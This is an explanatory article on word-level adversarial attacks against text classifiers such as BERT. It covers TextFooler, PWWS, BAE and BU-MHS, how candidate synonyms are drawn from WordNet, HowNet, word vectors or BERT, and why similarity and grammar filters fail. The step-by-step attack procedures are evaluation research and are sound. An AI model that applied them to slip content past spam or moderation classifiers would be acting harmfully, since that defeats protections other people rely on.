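# Keeping adversarial text fluent: phrase replacement and language-model constraints in word-level attacks

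## How word-level attacks work and what makes an example valid

A text classifier assigns a text to a category, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or "spam" or "not spam" for an email. An adversarial example is an input altered so that the model classifies it wrongly, although a human reader would still give the original answer. A word-level attack makes adversarial examples by replacing words with other words, without misspelling any. The model under attack is called the victim model. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a classifier rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. When "spotless" replaced "perfect", the classifier rated the sentence negative with 100% confidence.

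Researchers run such attacks to find out how much a classifier depends on particular wordings. The altered text has to keep the original meaning and read like ordinary writing. Otherwise, a wrong answer may only show that the classifier received a broken sentence or one with a different meaning. Most of the foundational experiments date from 2018 to 2022 and used classifiers that are small by today's standards.

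### Why a change to a text is visible

The idea came from image recognition. A classifier receives a picture as a grid of numbers, and an attacker can change all of them by amounts too small for a person to notice. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* reproduces a well-known example in which a classifier labels a photograph of a pig as an airliner after someone adds a little noise, although the original and altered pictures look the same.

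An attacker cannot change a word such as "film" slightly, only keep it or replace it with another word, and anyone who compares the two texts can find the difference. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, conclude that all changes to text are perceptible. They add that the usual image methods do not carry over to text, because those methods follow a gradient (the direction in which a tiny change to the input raises the model's error fastest) and words cannot be changed in tiny steps.

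Some changes below the level of words are invisible to the reader. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a code, includes characters with no width. *Fall of Giants* (2021) lists 24 that an attacker can exploit and describes how they disturb a model's processing while the reader sees nothing. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports that, in a check on real phones, invisible characters and look-alike letters survived transmission and looked identical on Android and iOS. Such tricks leave the words as they were, so they are not word-level attacks.

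A word-level attack therefore aims to preserve the text's meaning rather than its appearance. The altered text should be a paraphrase that a reader would label the same way as the original.

### The four parts of an attack

TextAttack is an open-source Python library that lets researchers run published attacks on the same models and data. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) still cites it as a reusable framework. The library builds every attack from four parts:

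- a goal, which settles what counts as success, usually any wrong label;
- a source of candidates, the words or phrases that the attack may put in place of the original ones (the library's term is "transformation");
- constraints, the tests that a changed text must pass before the attack may use it;
- a search method, which decides which words to change and in what order.

Suppose a classifier rates the review "The plot is gripping and the ending is clever" positive with a confidence of 0.97, and an attacker wants to change the label to negative. The review and scores are invented, but the procedure is that of TextFooler, the attack that Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*

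The search starts by ranking the words. TextFooler deletes each word in turn, sends the shortened text to the classifier and records the fall in confidence:

importance of a word = confidence in the correct label with the word − confidence without it

If deleting a word flips the label, the score also includes the rise in confidence for the new label. Deleting "gripping" lowers the confidence to 0.78, so the word scores 0.19. "Clever" scores 0.12, and "plot" and "ending" score close to zero. TextFooler skips very common words such as "the" and "is", because replacing them tends to break the grammar, and starts with "gripping" because it has the highest score.

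Candidate replacements come from word vectors, which are lists of numbers arranged so that words of similar meaning lie close together. TextFooler takes up to 50 of the nearest words whose cosine similarity to the original word is above 0.7. Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two vectors and equals 1 when they point the same way. Suppose the candidates for "gripping" are "riveting", "absorbing", "seizing" and "grip". A part-of-speech constraint removes "grip" because it is not an adjective. Another constraint removes "seizing" because using it lowers the whole review's similarity to the original below a preset threshold.

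The classifier now rates the review 0.93 positive with "riveting" and 0.74 with "absorbing". Neither word flips the label, so the attack keeps "absorbing", which lowered the confidence more, and tries replacing "clever". "Smart" lowers the confidence to 0.58, "ingenious" to 0.44 and "cunning" to 0.31. The last two flip the label. TextFooler chooses "ingenious" because it keeps the sentence closer to the original, even though "cunning" lowered the confidence more. The result is "The plot is absorbing and the ending is ingenious", which readers would still call positive.

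The run took 15 queries to the classifier: one for the original, nine for the deletions and five for the candidates. Real runs need more. Against a classifier built on the language model BERT, Jin and colleagues used 166 queries on average for review sentences of about 20 words and 1,134 for full reviews of about 215 words.

TextFooler uses a greedy search, which deals with one word at a time and does not return to earlier words. Alzantot and colleagues used a genetic algorithm instead. Their attack keeps 60 altered versions of a text, favours those closest to the wrong label, combines pairs of them and alters the results again, for at most 20 rounds.

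### Access to the victim and attack success rate

Both attacks assume black-box access. The attacker does not know the victim model's architecture, parameters or training data, and can only submit texts and see the predictions with their confidence scores. An attacker with white-box access can inspect the model's internals. *destroR* (2025) gives the example of HotFlip, which uses the model's gradients to pick the characters or words to flip.

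*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who can only query a model for labels, perhaps a limited number of times. TextFooler's word ranking would be of little use to this attacker, because deleting a single word usually leaves the label unchanged.

The usual measure of an attack is its success rate:

attack success rate = correctly classified texts that the attack turns into errors ÷ correctly classified texts that it attacks

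Texts that the victim already gets wrong do not count, because there is nothing left to break. TextAttack works through a run on 200 film-review sentences. The victim got 43 wrong from the start. The attack fooled it on 128 of the other 157, a success rate of 81.5%. The victim was still right on 29 of the 200, so its accuracy under attack was 14.5%. (That attack misspelled words instead of replacing them, but the arithmetic is the same.)

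Many papers report only the classifier's accuracy before and after the attack. The success rate is then the fall in accuracy divided by the original accuracy. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) compares a new word-level attack, GAversary, with the older BAE on a BERT classifier that starts at 95.1% accuracy. GAversary lowers this to 73.2% and BAE to 81.6%, for success rates of about 23% and 14%. But GAversary also changed 12.3% of the words, compared with 7.3% for BAE, and its texts were less similar to the originals. Readers therefore can't tell from the success rate alone whether an attack searches better or simply changes more of the text.

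### What a valid example has to satisfy

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) sorts the requirements for a valid adversarial example into four groups and illustrates each with a version of Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that violates it.

| Requirement | Version that violates it | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? | The comparison is a different one |
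| Grammar | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? | The verb has the wrong form |
| Overlap with the original | Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? | Too many characters differ |
| No suspicion | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? | "Gonna" dates from 1806 at the earliest |

Keeping the meaning usually keeps the correct label, but not in every task, so a tester has to check both. If a classifier has to tell Modern from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the correct label. The meaning can also change while the correct label stays the same. A classifier that sorts poems by form should give the winter's day line the same label as the summer's day one.

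Overlap with the original text is a separate requirement, because a complete rewrite can be flawless English with the same meaning and still share few words with the original. Requiring overlap makes sense when the test is about small edits. Word-level attacks often do this by capping the share of words changed; Alzantot and colleagues allowed 20% for film reviews. Whether a sentence looks suspicious depends on the setting, since one that passes in a young child's homework may look odd in an academic paper.

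A valid adversarial example, in the full sense, keeps the original meaning and label, adds no grammatical errors and does not look tampered with. Some papers use "valid" more narrowly. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), a survey of 378 people, calls a text valid if readers still give it the original label, and treats naturalness, or whether the text seems human-written, separately.

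Attacks often produce text that meets one requirement and misses another. Alzantot and colleagues attacked a negative review by changing "terrible acting" to "horrific acting" and "kids" to "youngsters", and the classifier switched to positive. The review is as hostile as before, but "the one part I considered slightly funny" became "the one part I regarded slightly funny", which lacks an "as" after "regarded". Morris and colleagues checked two leading attacks and found that such violations were common.

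### Automatic checks: language models and sentence encoders

An attack may try hundreds of versions of a single text, too many for people to read during the search, so attacks use two kinds of model to check them instead.

A language model assigns probabilities to words in context, and perplexity turns these into a score for a whole text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(word | context) )

N is the number of words, and the sum is over all N words. A lower score means the text is more predictable. The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* illustrates the scale with a language whose only words are red, blue and green. If the model gives each word a probability of one third, every text has a perplexity of 3, because there are three equally likely choices at each step. If it gives red 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, the text "red red red red blue" has a perplexity of 1.89.

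Replacing one red with green raises the perplexity to 2.87, an increase of about 50%. In a 200-word text, an equally improbable swap would raise perplexity by only about 1% if the other probabilities stayed the same. A long review can therefore contain one bad word and still stay under a limit on its overall perplexity.

Perplexity scores from different models are not comparable either. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* warns that perplexity depends on how a model divides text into tokens (words or pieces of words). Even the same GPT-2 model scored 19.44 or 16.44 on the same data, depending on how much preceding text it could use at each step.

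GPT-2 is a left-to-right model, which predicts each word from the words before it. A masked language model predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides. BERT, the best-known masked model, learned to do this by filling gaps in ordinary text, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Masked Language Models*. For the gap in "The plot is ___ and the ending is clever", such a model can use the second half of the sentence, which makes it a natural source of candidates. But "thin" may fit the gap as well as "absorbing", and it reverses the judgement of the plot. Fluency, the degree to which a text reads as if a competent writer wrote it, therefore doesn't guarantee that the meaning is kept. Perplexity in its standard form is also not well defined for masked models, because the formula uses only the words before each word as context.

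To check that a changed sentence keeps its meaning, attacks mostly use a sentence encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a vector. The Universal Sentence Encoder (USE; Cer, Yang and colleagues, 2018) outputs 512 numbers for any English sentence. Two sentences with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. On a standard set of sentence pairs, the similarity scores from its more accurate version had a correlation of 0.78 with human judgements, which is good but allows many errors on individual pairs.

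The encoder's designers preferred a score based on the angle itself, while TextFooler uses its cosine. A cosine of 0.90 corresponds to 0.86 on the angular scale, so testers need to know which scale a threshold uses to interpret it.

Morris and colleagues sorted 16 published attacks by their parts. Four of them show how differently attacks combine these tools:

| Attack | Source of candidates | Constraints | Search |
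|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Nearby word vectors | Word-vector distance, part of speech, USE similarity | Greedy, by word importance |
| Genetic attack | Nearby word vectors | Word-vector distance, share of words changed, language-model perplexity | Genetic algorithm |
| BAE | BERT's predictions for a hidden word | USE similarity | Greedy, by word importance |
| PSO | HowNet, a dictionary that labels words with minimal units of meaning (sememes) | None of these | Particle swarm, another population method |

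All four also leave very common words unchanged. Of the 16 attacks, only the genetic attack, a faster variant of it and one other used a language model as a constraint. The other 13 relied on the source of their candidate replacements, or on checks designed for other purposes, to keep the text fluent.

### How natural the text must be

Before choosing constraints, a tester has to decide how natural the text needs to be. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five sets of rules for an attacker. The strictest requires a change that no human can detect, which is impossible with word replacement. The second allows obvious changes as long as the content survives, just as people watching a pirated boxing match do not mind odd cropping. Under the next two, the attacker starts from nothing and needs only an input that looks genuine, or one that carries a certain content. The loosest rules allow any input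 at all.

What counts as a valid example depends partly on the purpose of the test. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, argues that invalid words and broken syntax are acceptable only when the aim is to harden the attacked model. In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) list security, evaluation, explanation and extra training data as separate uses of adversarial examples, and criticize most work for mixing them.

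What makes an adversarial example valid depends on the purpose of the test. If the test measures whether a classifier copes with ordinary paraphrase, the example must keep the meaning, label and grammar intact, but it can include an informal word like "gonna". In a test of a filter for forged Shakespeare, "gonna" would make the example invalid because the style has to match too.

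## Why swapping single words so often breaks a sentence

A word-level attack usually picks each replacement separately, but a word's meaning and form depend on the words around it. "High" means tall in "high fence" but not in "high school". A replacement can be a listed synonym of the original word, or one of its nearest neighbours among word vectors, and still be wrong for the sentence.

### How a swap goes wrong

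Many words have several senses, and a thesaurus lists synonyms for each sense. *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) shows a news item in which an attack called PWWS changed "an information technology company" to "an entropy technology company". Entropy is a mathematical measure of information, so the two words can be synonyms in information theory, but not in a story about a firm moving its headquarters.

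PWWS also replaced "Bush" with "Equine" in "Why did president Bush get his Masters degree?" The error more likely came from PWWS's separate rule for swapping names, described below, than from confusing the surname with the plant, since "equine" means horse-like and no sense of "bush" is close to that.

A swap can also break a fixed phrase, even if the new word is a fair synonym of the old one elsewhere. *Bigram and Unigram Based Text Attack via Adaptive Monotonic Heuristic Search*, by Yang, Liu and colleagues, gives the examples of "high school" becoming "tall school" and "New York" becoming "Fresh York". Real attacks make similar errors, as when PWWS turned "How do I become a baseball player?" into "How do I go a baseball actor?" Both new words are synonyms in other contexts, since "go" can replace "become" in "become mad" and a player on a stage is an actor. Yang and colleagues instead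 replace both words of a phrase together, for example "high school" with "secondary school".

A substituted word can also have the wrong inflection, the change of form that marks tense or number. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) reprints a story about Venezuela in which "Recall Vote" became "Recall Voted" and "world oil market" became "world oil marketed". Readers can still work out the meaning, but no competent writer would produce either phrase.

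Other replacements keep the meaning but have the wrong register, or level of formality. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) includes examples in which "dog" became "canine" in a sentence about a dog on a leash, and "best" became "bestest" in a review's phrase "the best oliver stone flick". When Yang and colleagues ran their own attack on the question about the president, "Bush" became "Dubyuh", a joke spelling of his nickname.

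Some swaps reverse the meaning. Researchers compute a word's vector from the words that tend to appear near it, and opposites appear near many of the same words, so their vectors are similar. In GloVe, a widely used set of vectors, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" are "pricey", "cheaper" and "costly", as Yang and colleagues point out. Masked language models have the same weakness, because opposites often fit the same gap.

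A replacement may also name something related but different. In examples that Chiang and Lee reprint, TextFooler changed the location of arthritis patients from Singapore to Malaysia, the value of a prize from 10 million dollars to 10 billion, and a "manned rocket" to a "desolate bomb".

Some of these failures change the correct label. The arthritis story keeps its news topic when a swap places the patients in Malaysia, but a restaurant review becomes negative when "bad" replaces "good". A classifier that then changes its answer is correct, so the attack has not found an error.

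### Where the candidates come from

WordNet is a database of English that groups words into about 117,000 sets of synonyms, with a separate set for each sense. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, built PWWS on it. The attack works as follows:

1. For each word, it collects the WordNet synonyms of every sense. If the word is a name, it adds another name of the same type, such as a person or a place. It picks the most frequent one that never occurs in training texts with the correct label.
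2. It tries each candidate in the text and keeps the one that lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label most.
3. It measures the saliency of each original word, which is the fall in confidence when a marker for an unknown word takes its place.
4. It ranks the words by a score that combines both measurements, and replaces them in that order until the label changes.

The score is:

priority of a word = softmax(saliency) × fall in confidence with the best candidate

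Softmax turns the saliencies of all the words into positive weights that add up to 1. A word comes early in the order if the classifier relies on it and a damaging synonym exists.

On film reviews, PWWS cut the accuracy of a small convolutional network from 86.55% to 5.50% while changing 3.81% of the words. On AG News, a set of short news items in four topic classes, it cut accuracy from 90.56% to 56.72% while changing 16.76% of the words.

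The procedure doesn't check which sense of a word the text uses. The second step probably makes wrong senses more common, because a synonym from another subject pulls the text away from its topic, which lowers the classifier's confidence more. The version of PWWS in TextAttack has no constraint on similarity or grammar. Its only constraints are that it skips very common words and doesn't change the same word twice.

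HowNet offers more candidates than WordNet. It labels each sense of over 100,000 English and Chinese words, using a set of about 2,000 sememes. Zang and colleagues let one word replace another if they share a part of speech and a sense of one has the same sememes as a sense of the other. This gave them between 11 and 14 candidates per word on three datasets, compared with three or four from WordNet. They also report three or four from word vectors, but they capped that source at four.

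Zang and colleagues compare sources of substitutes using the word "pie" in a sentence about a pie dish. WordNet has no synonym for it, and word vectors produced "tart", "cake" and "shoemaker", among others. HowNet produced more than 60 candidates, including "cake", "pizza", "cheese" and "popcorn". Zang and colleagues count many of these as appropriate, but replacing "pie" with "cheese" changes what the sentence means. Sememes often describe a category of things, so words with the same sememes can be related but differ in meaning. They can also differ in register, as "dog" and "canine" do. Some substitutes fit the wrong sense, because a candidate can match any sense of the original word, including one the sentence doesn't use.

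Yang and colleagues use a looser rule that requires only one shared sememe. A version of their attack that combined WordNet with HowNet but did not replace phrases turned the baseball question into "How do I become a cubicle player?"

Human ratings have not shown a clear difference between these sources. Zang and colleagues took samples of 200 altered film-review sentences and asked three people to label each one. In attacks on BERT, readers still gave the original label to 74.5% of the examples built from word vectors, 72.0% of those from HowNet and 66.5% of those from WordNet. In attacks on an LSTM, an older kind of network, WordNet scored highest at 72.0% and word vectors lowest at 65.5%. None of these differences was statistically significant, and each source was paired with its own search method. Readers gave the original label to 90.0% of the unaltered sentences, significantly more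 than for any of the attacks.

The third source is the set of word vectors that TextFooler and the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues use. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) adjusts ordinary vectors using lists of known synonyms and antonyms. The method balances pushing antonyms apart, pulling synonyms together and keeping each word close to its original neighbours.

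Counter-fitting handles opposites well but leaves many merely related words close together, because its third aim is to preserve the old neighbourhoods. *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017) adds that counter-fitting moves the words of each listed pair without considering their relation to other words. Each word also has only one vector for all its senses.

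Chiang and Lee list the neighbours of words in a headline that begins "The Race is On: Second Private Team Sets Launch Date". The neighbours of "Private" include "Personal", but also "Undercover" and "Soldier". Those of "Sets" include "Establishes", "Betting" and the bare form "Set". Those of "On" even include the French "Sur" and the Spanish "Sobre".

Jin and colleagues chose these vectors for TextFooler because they had the best results at the time on a test of how well vectors match human similarity judgements. They note that taking more neighbours, or accepting more distant ones, gives the attack more candidates but makes the altered text less similar to the original. TextFooler cut a BERT classifier's accuracy on AG News from 94.2% to 12.5%, but it changed 22.0% of the words. Chiang and Lee list the attack's word-similarity threshold as 0.5, while Jin and colleagues give 0.7. Chiang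 and Lee also list a part-of-speech rule that lets verbs and nouns replace each other.

A masked language model can supply candidates in two ways. In infilling, the attack hides the word and takes the words the model rates most probable for the gap. In reconstruction, it leaves the word visible and takes words the model rates as probable in that position. Unlike a thesaurus, both methods use the context, so their candidates should fit the sentence's grammar better.

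But a word can fit a gap without being related in meaning to the original word. For "Team" in the spaceflight headline, infilling produced "fund", "google", "helicopter" and "charity". Reconstruction produced "crew" and "club", which are closer, but also "weekend" and "button". This source tends to produce opposites and words that change the subject. It also handles names poorly, as in a news item where the company name "Turner Newall" became "Turner network".

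### How many candidates are synonyms

Chiang and Lee tested whether these sources provide synonyms. For their main results, they used a public collection of adversarial examples that other researchers had made with TextAttack, and focused on a BERT classifier trained on AG News. The test set has 7,600 items with an average length of about 39 words. PWWS succeeded on 57.25% of its attempts and TextFooler on 81.39%.

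Their first experiment sorted the replacements PWWS made in 4,140 successful examples. For each original word, a program from the NLTK toolkit chose the WordNet sense that best fitted the text. A replacement counted as a right-sense synonym if it belonged to the synonym set for that sense, and as a wrong-sense synonym if it belonged to another of the word's sets. A separate class held inflected and derived forms, such as "recommends" or "recommendation" for "recommend".

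Synonyms of a word can match different senses of it. An example in one paper is the review "I highly recommend it". "Commend" is a synonym of "recommend" in the sense of expressing a good opinion, which is what the reviewer means. "Urge" is a synonym in the sense of pushing for something, so "I highly urge it" does not express the reviewer's opinion.

Of 26,600 replacement words, 20.2% were synonyms of the original word in the sense used in the sentence, 75.4% were synonyms of another of its senses, and about 3.8% were inflected or derived forms. An appendix adds a class for unrelated words, which changes the first two shares only slightly, to 16.2% and 73.2%. The shares were also similar for three other victim models.

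One headline shows how these errors accumulate. "Ky. Company Wins Grant to Study Peptides" became "Ky. Company profits yield to bailiwick Peptides". Each new word is related to some sense of the word it replaced. For example, a bailiwick is a field of study. In the next line, "A company" became "amp company", presumably because "A" is the symbol for the ampere.

Ren and colleagues, by contrast, reported from their own human evaluation that PWWS preserves meaning well. Text length may explain part of the disagreement. PWWS changed fewer than 4% of the words in their long film reviews, where one odd word is easy to overlook, but 17.6% of the words in the news items that Chiang and Lee studied.

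The count depends on WordNet being correct and on a program that can pick the wrong sense of a word, so some synonyms counted as wrong-sense may be acceptable to a reader. The count can also miss bad substitutions, because even a right-sense synonym may not combine well with the words around it. Chiang and Lee therefore treat membership of the right synonym set as a minimum requirement. Based on the result, they first recommend that an attack using WordNet work out the word's sense before looking for synonyms.

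The second experiment examined the other sources except HowNet. For each word that TextFooler had replaced, Chiang and Lee collected 30 candidates each from counter-fitted vectors, BERT infilling and BERT reconstruction. They sorted the candidates as before, adding a class for antonyms. The table gives the average number of candidates in each class per list of 30.

| Source | Right-sense synonyms | Wrong-sense synonyms | Other forms of the same word | Antonyms | Everything else |
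|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 1.55 | 0 | 27.22 |
| BERT infilling | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 28.93 |
| BERT reconstruction | 0.14 | 0.58 | 1.19 | 0.09 | 27.99 |

At these rates, counter-fitted vectors yield one synonym with the right sense for every four or five words attacked, and BERT infilling yields one for every 12 or 13. A shorter candidate list would contain fewer bad substitutes but would also lower the attack success rate, so attacks rarely use one.

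The last column is the least certain part of the study. Chiang and Lee call these words mostly unrelated and print lists of them, but they did not ask people to rate them. Some are probably good replacements. WordNet has no synonym for "pie", so their method would leave even "tart" unclassified. The lists support their general judgement, since few readers would accept "Equipments" or "helicopter" as a replacement for "Team". But without ratings, we can't tell what share of the 27 to 29 leftover candidates readers would reject.

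TextFooler's swaps suggest that the constraints meant to remove an attack's worst candidates do little to favour synonyms. Right-sense synonyms made up about 0.7% of the candidates from word vectors and 0.8% of the 49,510 swaps that TextFooler made against the same classifier. Unclassified words made up about 91% in both cases. The comparison is rough because TextFooler considers up to 50 neighbours instead of 30.

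### How well the usual filters work

The simplest filter accepts a candidate only if its vector is close enough to the original word's. This works if synonyms for the word's sense in the sentence are closer than bad candidates. Chiang and Lee checked whether they are by comparing these synonyms with one kind of bad candidate at a time.

They measured the filter by the area under its precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of accepted words that are right-sense synonyms, and recall is the share of all right-sense synonyms that the filter accepts. Making the threshold stricter usually raises precision and lowers recall. The area combines the results for all thresholds into one number. A perfect filter scores 1.0, and the authors give 0.5 as the score for a random filter.

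| Kind of candidate to separate from right-sense synonyms | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Wrong-sense synonyms | 0.627 |
| Inflected or derived forms of the same word | 0.433 |

The filter removes antonyms almost perfectly, because counter-fitting has already moved their vectors apart. It also removes random words well. It does little against wrong-sense synonyms, because each word has one vector for all its senses. The score of 0.433 means that "recommends" is typically closer to "recommend" than a true synonym such as "commend" is.

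Attacks also use a sentence encoder as a filter, comparing all or part of the altered text with the original. To test this filter, Chiang and Lee took the positions that TextFooler had changed and filled between one and ten of them with a single kind of replacement. They then used the encoder USE to measure how similar the new text was to the original within seven words on either side of the latest change.

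Texts with antonyms had similarity scores about as high as texts with synonyms, whether or not the synonyms had the right sense. Even random common words left the similarity at roughly 0.80 or above. Attacks often set their threshold at about 0.85 or lower, so a few random words could pass. Inflected and derived forms scored highest. The ranges for the different kinds of replacement overlapped so much that no single threshold could separate good swaps from bad ones.

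Comparing complete texts worked even less well, because the unchanged words raised the similarity further. Two encoders trained on human similarity ratings were better at detecting antonyms, but the one with detailed results still could not separate right senses from wrong ones very well. Two stronger general-purpose encoders had much the same problem as USE. The authors suggest that most encoders never learn to distinguish sentences that share nearly all their words, which this filter requires. They propose trying encoders designed to detect small differences, such as DiffCSE.

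These weaknesses matter most for attacks that take candidates from BERT and check them only with a sentence encoder. BERT sometimes proposes antonyms, and the encoder does not reliably remove them. In practice, antonyms were rare, at least by WordNet's definition. Of the 2,380 word swaps that the BERT-based attack BAE made on AG News, eight used antonyms and 89.4% were unclassified.

The last filter in the study was LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker. Chiang and Lee selected 1,039 news items in which it found no errors and changed the verbs by a rule meant to make every sentence ungrammatical, such as turning "wins" into "win" and "won" into "winning". The rule altered an average of 4.37 verbs per text, but LanguageTool reported an average of only 0.97 errors per text. It found no errors in a text that began "IBM to hires even more new workers".

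### Why a stricter threshold can make the grammar worse

A tester who sees bad swaps will naturally raise the similarity threshold. This removes distant words first and other forms of the original word last. In an invented example, "recommends" has a similarity of 0.92 to "recommend", "urge" 0.74 and "commend" 0.71. A threshold of 0.7 admits all three. At 0.8 only "recommends" is left, so the attack can either write "I highly recommends it" or leave the word unchanged.

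The other filters offer little protection. A part-of-speech check that distinguishes only nouns, verbs and adjectives accepts one verb form in place of another. The sentence encoder gives such changes its highest scores, and LanguageTool misses many of them.

The adversarial examples show the same pattern. When TextFooler attacked the BERT classifier, 5.0% of its swaps replaced a word with an inflected or derived form of that word. The share was 43.2% in a stricter version of the attack, which raised the word-similarity threshold to 0.9 and the sentence-similarity threshold to 0.98 and added the grammar checker LanguageTool. Chiang and Lee describe most such swaps as ungrammatical.

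The stricter settings did reduce the share of unclassified words from 90.9% to 42.9% and raise that of right-sense synonyms from 0.8% to 4.3%. The attack also made 1,227 swaps instead of 49,510, so the number of inflected and derived forms fell from 2,471 to 530. A higher threshold can therefore make each remaining swap more likely to be a grammatical error, even as the total number of errors falls.

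A tester can avoid much of this by choosing the word and its form in separate steps. Zang and colleagues reduce words to their base forms before looking for substitutes, then give the substitute the inflection the sentence needs. An attack could also reject any candidate with the same base form as the original, which would rule out replacing "recommend" with "recommends" at every threshold. Chiang and Lee recommend testing the filters on deliberately damaged sentences before relying on them, as they did with LanguageTool.

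## Replacing two-word phrases from a thesaurus

An attack that looks up "high school" as a single entry won't turn it into "tall school". Yang and colleagues built a word-level attack on this idea in 2021 and called it BU-MHS, short for Bigram and Unigram based Monotonic Heuristic Search. A unigram is a single word, and a bigram is two adjacent words treated as a unit. The attack replaces a bigram where WordNet lists an alternative, and single words elsewhere. In an extended version, they renamed the attack BU-SPO and called the variant with an added meaning filter BU-SPOF. All three use the same search procedure.

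### How the attack collects candidates

The attack goes through the text from left to right. At each word, it takes these steps:

1. It joins the word to the next one and looks up the pair in WordNet.
2. If WordNet lists synonyms for the pair, they become the candidates. The attack then moves past both words and never replaces either of them alone.
3. If WordNet lists none, the attack pools candidates for the single word from WordNet and HowNet. They must have the same part of speech as the original, and a HowNet candidate must share at least one sememe with it.
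4. If the word is a name, the attack adds another name of the same type, by much the same rule as PWWS.
5. Like PWWS, it tries each candidate in the text and keeps the one that does the most damage, which means the largest fall in confidence in the correct label.

Every replaceable word or phrase now has one candidate. Looking up two-word phrases should result in fewer wrong senses, because a phrase usually has fewer senses than the words in it. For example, "player" can mean an actor, but "baseball player" can't.

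Because the attack checks phrases from left to right, it finds "high school" first in "high school teacher" and never looks up "school teacher". If WordNet has no synonym for a phrase, the attack treats the two words separately and may still break the phrase. An attack could avoid this by leaving both words unchanged when WordNet lists the phrase but has no synonym for it.

### Building up a set of changes

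The attack next decides which of these changes to combine. Suppose a classifier sorts headlines into sport and other news. It labels "Baseball player opens gym at high school" as sport with a confidence of 0.92, and the label flips if the confidence falls below 0.50. The headline, the candidates and the scores are invented.

| Original | Candidates and the confidence each one leaves | Candidate kept |
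|---|---|---|
| baseball player | ballplayer 0.66 | ballplayer |
| gym | gymnasium 0.81, court 0.70 | court |
| high school | secondary school 0.77 | secondary school |
| opens | launches 0.89 | launches |

No single change flips the label. An attack with a fixed order would rank the changes by how much each lowers the confidence and add them one at a time. "Ballplayer" and "court" together lower the confidence only to 0.58, so the attack would also add "secondary school". That lowers the confidence to 0.41, and the result is "Ballplayer opens court at secondary school".

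BU-MHS keeps the best change, "ballplayer", and tries it with each of the others. The confidence is 0.58 with "court", 0.47 with "secondary school" and 0.64 with "launches". Adding "secondary school" flips the label, so the attack returns "Ballplayer opens gym at secondary school", which has two changes instead of three.

The strongest and third-strongest changes together succeed where the two strongest fail because the effects of the changes aren't additive. Once "ballplayer" is in place, "court" lowers the confidence by only 0.08, compared with 0.22 on its own, while "secondary school" lowers it by 0.19, compared with 0.15 on its own. Yang and colleagues report finding such cases in practice, including some in which the three top-ranked changes failed together.

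If no combination had worked, the attack would have kept the best two changes and tried adding a third, and so on up to a limit of 20. It never undoes a change, so if "court" and "secondary school" could flip the label without "ballplayer", it would miss that combination. It also never returns to "gymnasium", which it dropped at the start.

These shortcuts reduce the number of queries. For a text with 40 replaceable words and ten candidates for each, choosing one candidate per word takes 400 queries. If the attack reuses those scores for the first round, making four changes takes at most 39 + 38 + 37 more queries, or 514 in total. Testing every candidate again in each round would take 1,540.

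BU-SPO stops at the first combination that flips the label. BU-SPOF tests all the combinations in that round and returns the successful one with the highest USE similarity to the original. If "ballplayer" with "court" had also flipped the label, BU-SPO would have returned it, because "gym" comes before "high school" in the text. BU-SPOF would have compared both versions and probably chosen "secondary school". But BU-SPOF can only choose among the successful combinations from one round, and there may often be just one.

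### Fixed and adaptive order in experiments

*BERT-ATTACK* (2020), which takes its candidates from BERT, tested how much the order of replacement matters when the victim model has to decide how two sentences are logically related. Replacing the most important words first cut the model's accuracy to 7.9% and changed 8.8% of the words. A random order cut accuracy to 20.2% and changed 12.2% of the words, while starting with the least important words cut it to 27.2% and changed 15.0%.

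A fixed ranking is much better than no ranking. To measure what an adaptive order adds, Yang and colleagues restricted their attack to single words from WordNet, the source that PWWS uses, and limited both attacks to 20 changes. The victim was a small convolutional network (CNN) trained on AG News. PWWS succeeded on 81.98% of the texts and changed 6.03 words on average, while the adaptive search succeeded on 85.76% and changed 4.82. Without the limit, PWWS succeeded on 85.48% and changed 6.29 words. In this test, the adaptive order mainly reduced the number of words changed, and much of its lead in success rate came from the limit.

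In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) ran a stricter comparison, changing only the search and keeping the candidates and constraints the same. Their adaptive greedy search tests every candidate for every remaining word in each round, so it is more thorough than BU-MHS. The table shows its success rates against BERT on Yelp reviews, which are fairly long, and on single sentences from film reviews, with the average number of queries in brackets.

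| Data and source of candidates | Fixed order, ranked by deletion | Fixed order, ranked as in PWWS | Adaptive greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, WordNet | 54.3% (238) | 58.2% (395) | 63.2% (1,480) |
| Yelp, HowNet | 91.9% (364) | 95.1% (1,300) | 93.2% (3,668) |
| Film reviews, WordNet | 54.0% (40) | 58.2% (71) | 59.4% (69) |
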